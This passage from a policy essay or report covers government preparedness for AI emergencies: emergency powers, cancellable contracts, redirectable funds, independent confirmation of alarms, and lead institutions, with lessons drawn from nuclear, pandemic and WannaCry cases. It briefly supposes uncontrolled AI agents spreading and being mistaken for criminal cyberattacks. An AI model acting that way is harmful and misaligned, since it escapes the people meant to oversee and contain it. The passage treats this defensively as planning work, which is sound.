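Plans also need fixed review dates. Britain had not revised its 2011 influenza strategy when COVID-19 arrived. An annual review seems reasonable for AI plans, with an extra one after a serious incident or a large jump in capabilities. However, frequent reviews take staff away from carrying out the plan, and repeated changes can discourage companies from investing in equipment. Officials might also put a new date on an old plan without revising it, or postpone a review when another emergency needs their staff. Requiring them to tell Parliament about a missed review would at least expose the delay.

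### Powers, contracts and money

Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. Officials could then demand data or temporarily restrict a company's operations, subject to judicial limits. This would save time, but the conditions can be based on the wrong measure, as happened in Britain's 2009 vaccine contracts.

Governments therefore also need authority to act on events that nobody listed, much as the Nunn-Lugar act covered whatever states might succeed the Soviet Union. An AI law could let a named minister use the same emergency powers in an unlisted case, as long as the minister published the reasons and the order expired within days unless Parliament renewed it.

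A mistaken order could shut down a service that hospitals rely on, and a government could misuse the power against a company it disliked. Officials might also be too cautious to use it, as IAEA staff were with special inspections before 1991. Using the power in exercises and minor cases would make that hesitation less likely.

Emergency purchases should be cancellable, because Britain could stop deliveries from Baxter in 2009 but had to negotiate an exit from the GSK contract. Suppose a government wants emergency computing capacity and specialist staff on call. A firm order costs £100 million, while a cancellable one costs £120 million if the government uses the capacity and staff and £30 million if it doesn't. The cancellable order is cheaper on average if the chance of needing them is below about 78%. But a supplier may refuse such terms, as GSK did, or serve customers with firm orders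 first in a shortage. Ministers could also cancel too early and find that the danger has returned.

Crisis bodies also need money they can redirect. The post-Soviet Nunn-Lugar programme, for example, depended on a transfer within the defence budget. A legislature could allow transfers between departments up to a fixed limit, provided it was promptly notified of each one. This would take money from other programmes and reduce legislators' control over spending. The money might also arrive before anyone could use it, as much of the Nunn-Lugar money did. An AI emergency could be over before officials had chosen projects to fund, so governments would need contracts and security-cleared staff in place beforehand.

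### Finding and confirming an emergency

Governments need to look beyond what known AI developers report, because nuclear inspectors who relied on declarations missed most of Iraq's programme. Gomez and colleagues give the example of influence campaigns, funded by Russian military intelligence, that used AI to produce false news articles. National intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the campaigns, but no developer's systems had shown any sign of them. The researchers also cite a finding that over a third of recent incidents in a public database have no known developer.

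An AI crisis body could therefore take reports from cloud companies, victims, security researchers and employees. Chatham House adds that outside groups could watch for unusual behaviour through the public versions of AI systems. This monitoring would cost money and could expose private data or trade secrets. It would still miss a model that someone runs on their own computers without attracting attention. Information also doesn't guarantee action, since several governments knew about A.Q. Khan for years but had other priorities.

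Officials should confirm an alarm independently before taking drastic steps, as American officers did in 1979 and 1980 when they caught false warnings by checking the sensors directly. In an AI incident, officials could compare the developer's records with those of the cloud company and the victim. The RAND exercise gives another reason to check, since blaming the wrong attacker could lead a government to confront a country whose help it needs.

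Checking takes time, during which an AI agent may spread. The sources may also be less independent than they look. If two agencies rely on the same company's logs, or use the same AI model to analyse different logs, one error could mislead both. Officials can limit the harm from waiting by taking reversible steps first, as bomber crews did when they started their engines but stayed on the ground. For example, they could isolate a suspect data centre for an hour and wait for confirmation before accusing another government.

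### Objections to broader preparation

A serious objection to having one body prepare for every crisis is that nobody may be clearly responsible for any particular one. Unclear responsibility weakened both Britain's pandemic planning and the response to Katrina. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, which would cost little. Governments should also name one for events that fit no class. The lead may still need to change during a crisis, for example if an apparent criminal cyberattack turns out to be the work of an uncontrolled AI agent. The plan must therefore specify who decides when to transfer command and how the first agency hands over its evidence.

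One objection to general preparation is that some AI threats will need specialised tools that take years to build. The pilot supports this objection. Twelve of the 13 capabilities needed preparation, and the only ones specific to the worst scenarios were for containment. A government that spent its whole budget on coordination could still be unable to stop a dangerous AI system. It should therefore fund tools early if they address severe dangers, are slow to build and have no substitute. The rest of the budget should favour general preparations, because experts disagree so much about which AI threat will come first.

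The nuclear and pandemic cases may also be poor guides to AI, which changes much faster. A reactor may run for decades with the same basic design, while an AI company can replace its leading model within months. Some methods from those cases clearly do not transfer. An inspector can weigh plutonium and notice that some is missing, but a similar check would not reveal that someone had copied a model, because the original would still be there.

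Lessons about how organisations behave are more likely to apply. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's health service, had not installed it. The attack moved far faster than an epidemic, yet the failure resembled the one after Exercise Alice, when officials knew what to do but did not finish it. Existing contacts between companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre helped by letting them share information quickly and informally.

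Private ownership distinguishes AI from the nuclear and pandemic cases less than it seems to, because private companies ran Three Mile Island and Fukushima, made the swine flu vaccine and supplied parts to Khan. But reactor regulators had the right to inspect plants and employed engineers who understood them. The players in RAND's exercise noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, so a government might have to ask for help from the company whose system caused the emergency. The government could reduce that dependence by arranging in advance to borrow specialists from competing companies and universities, though competitors may have reasons to exaggerate the fault.
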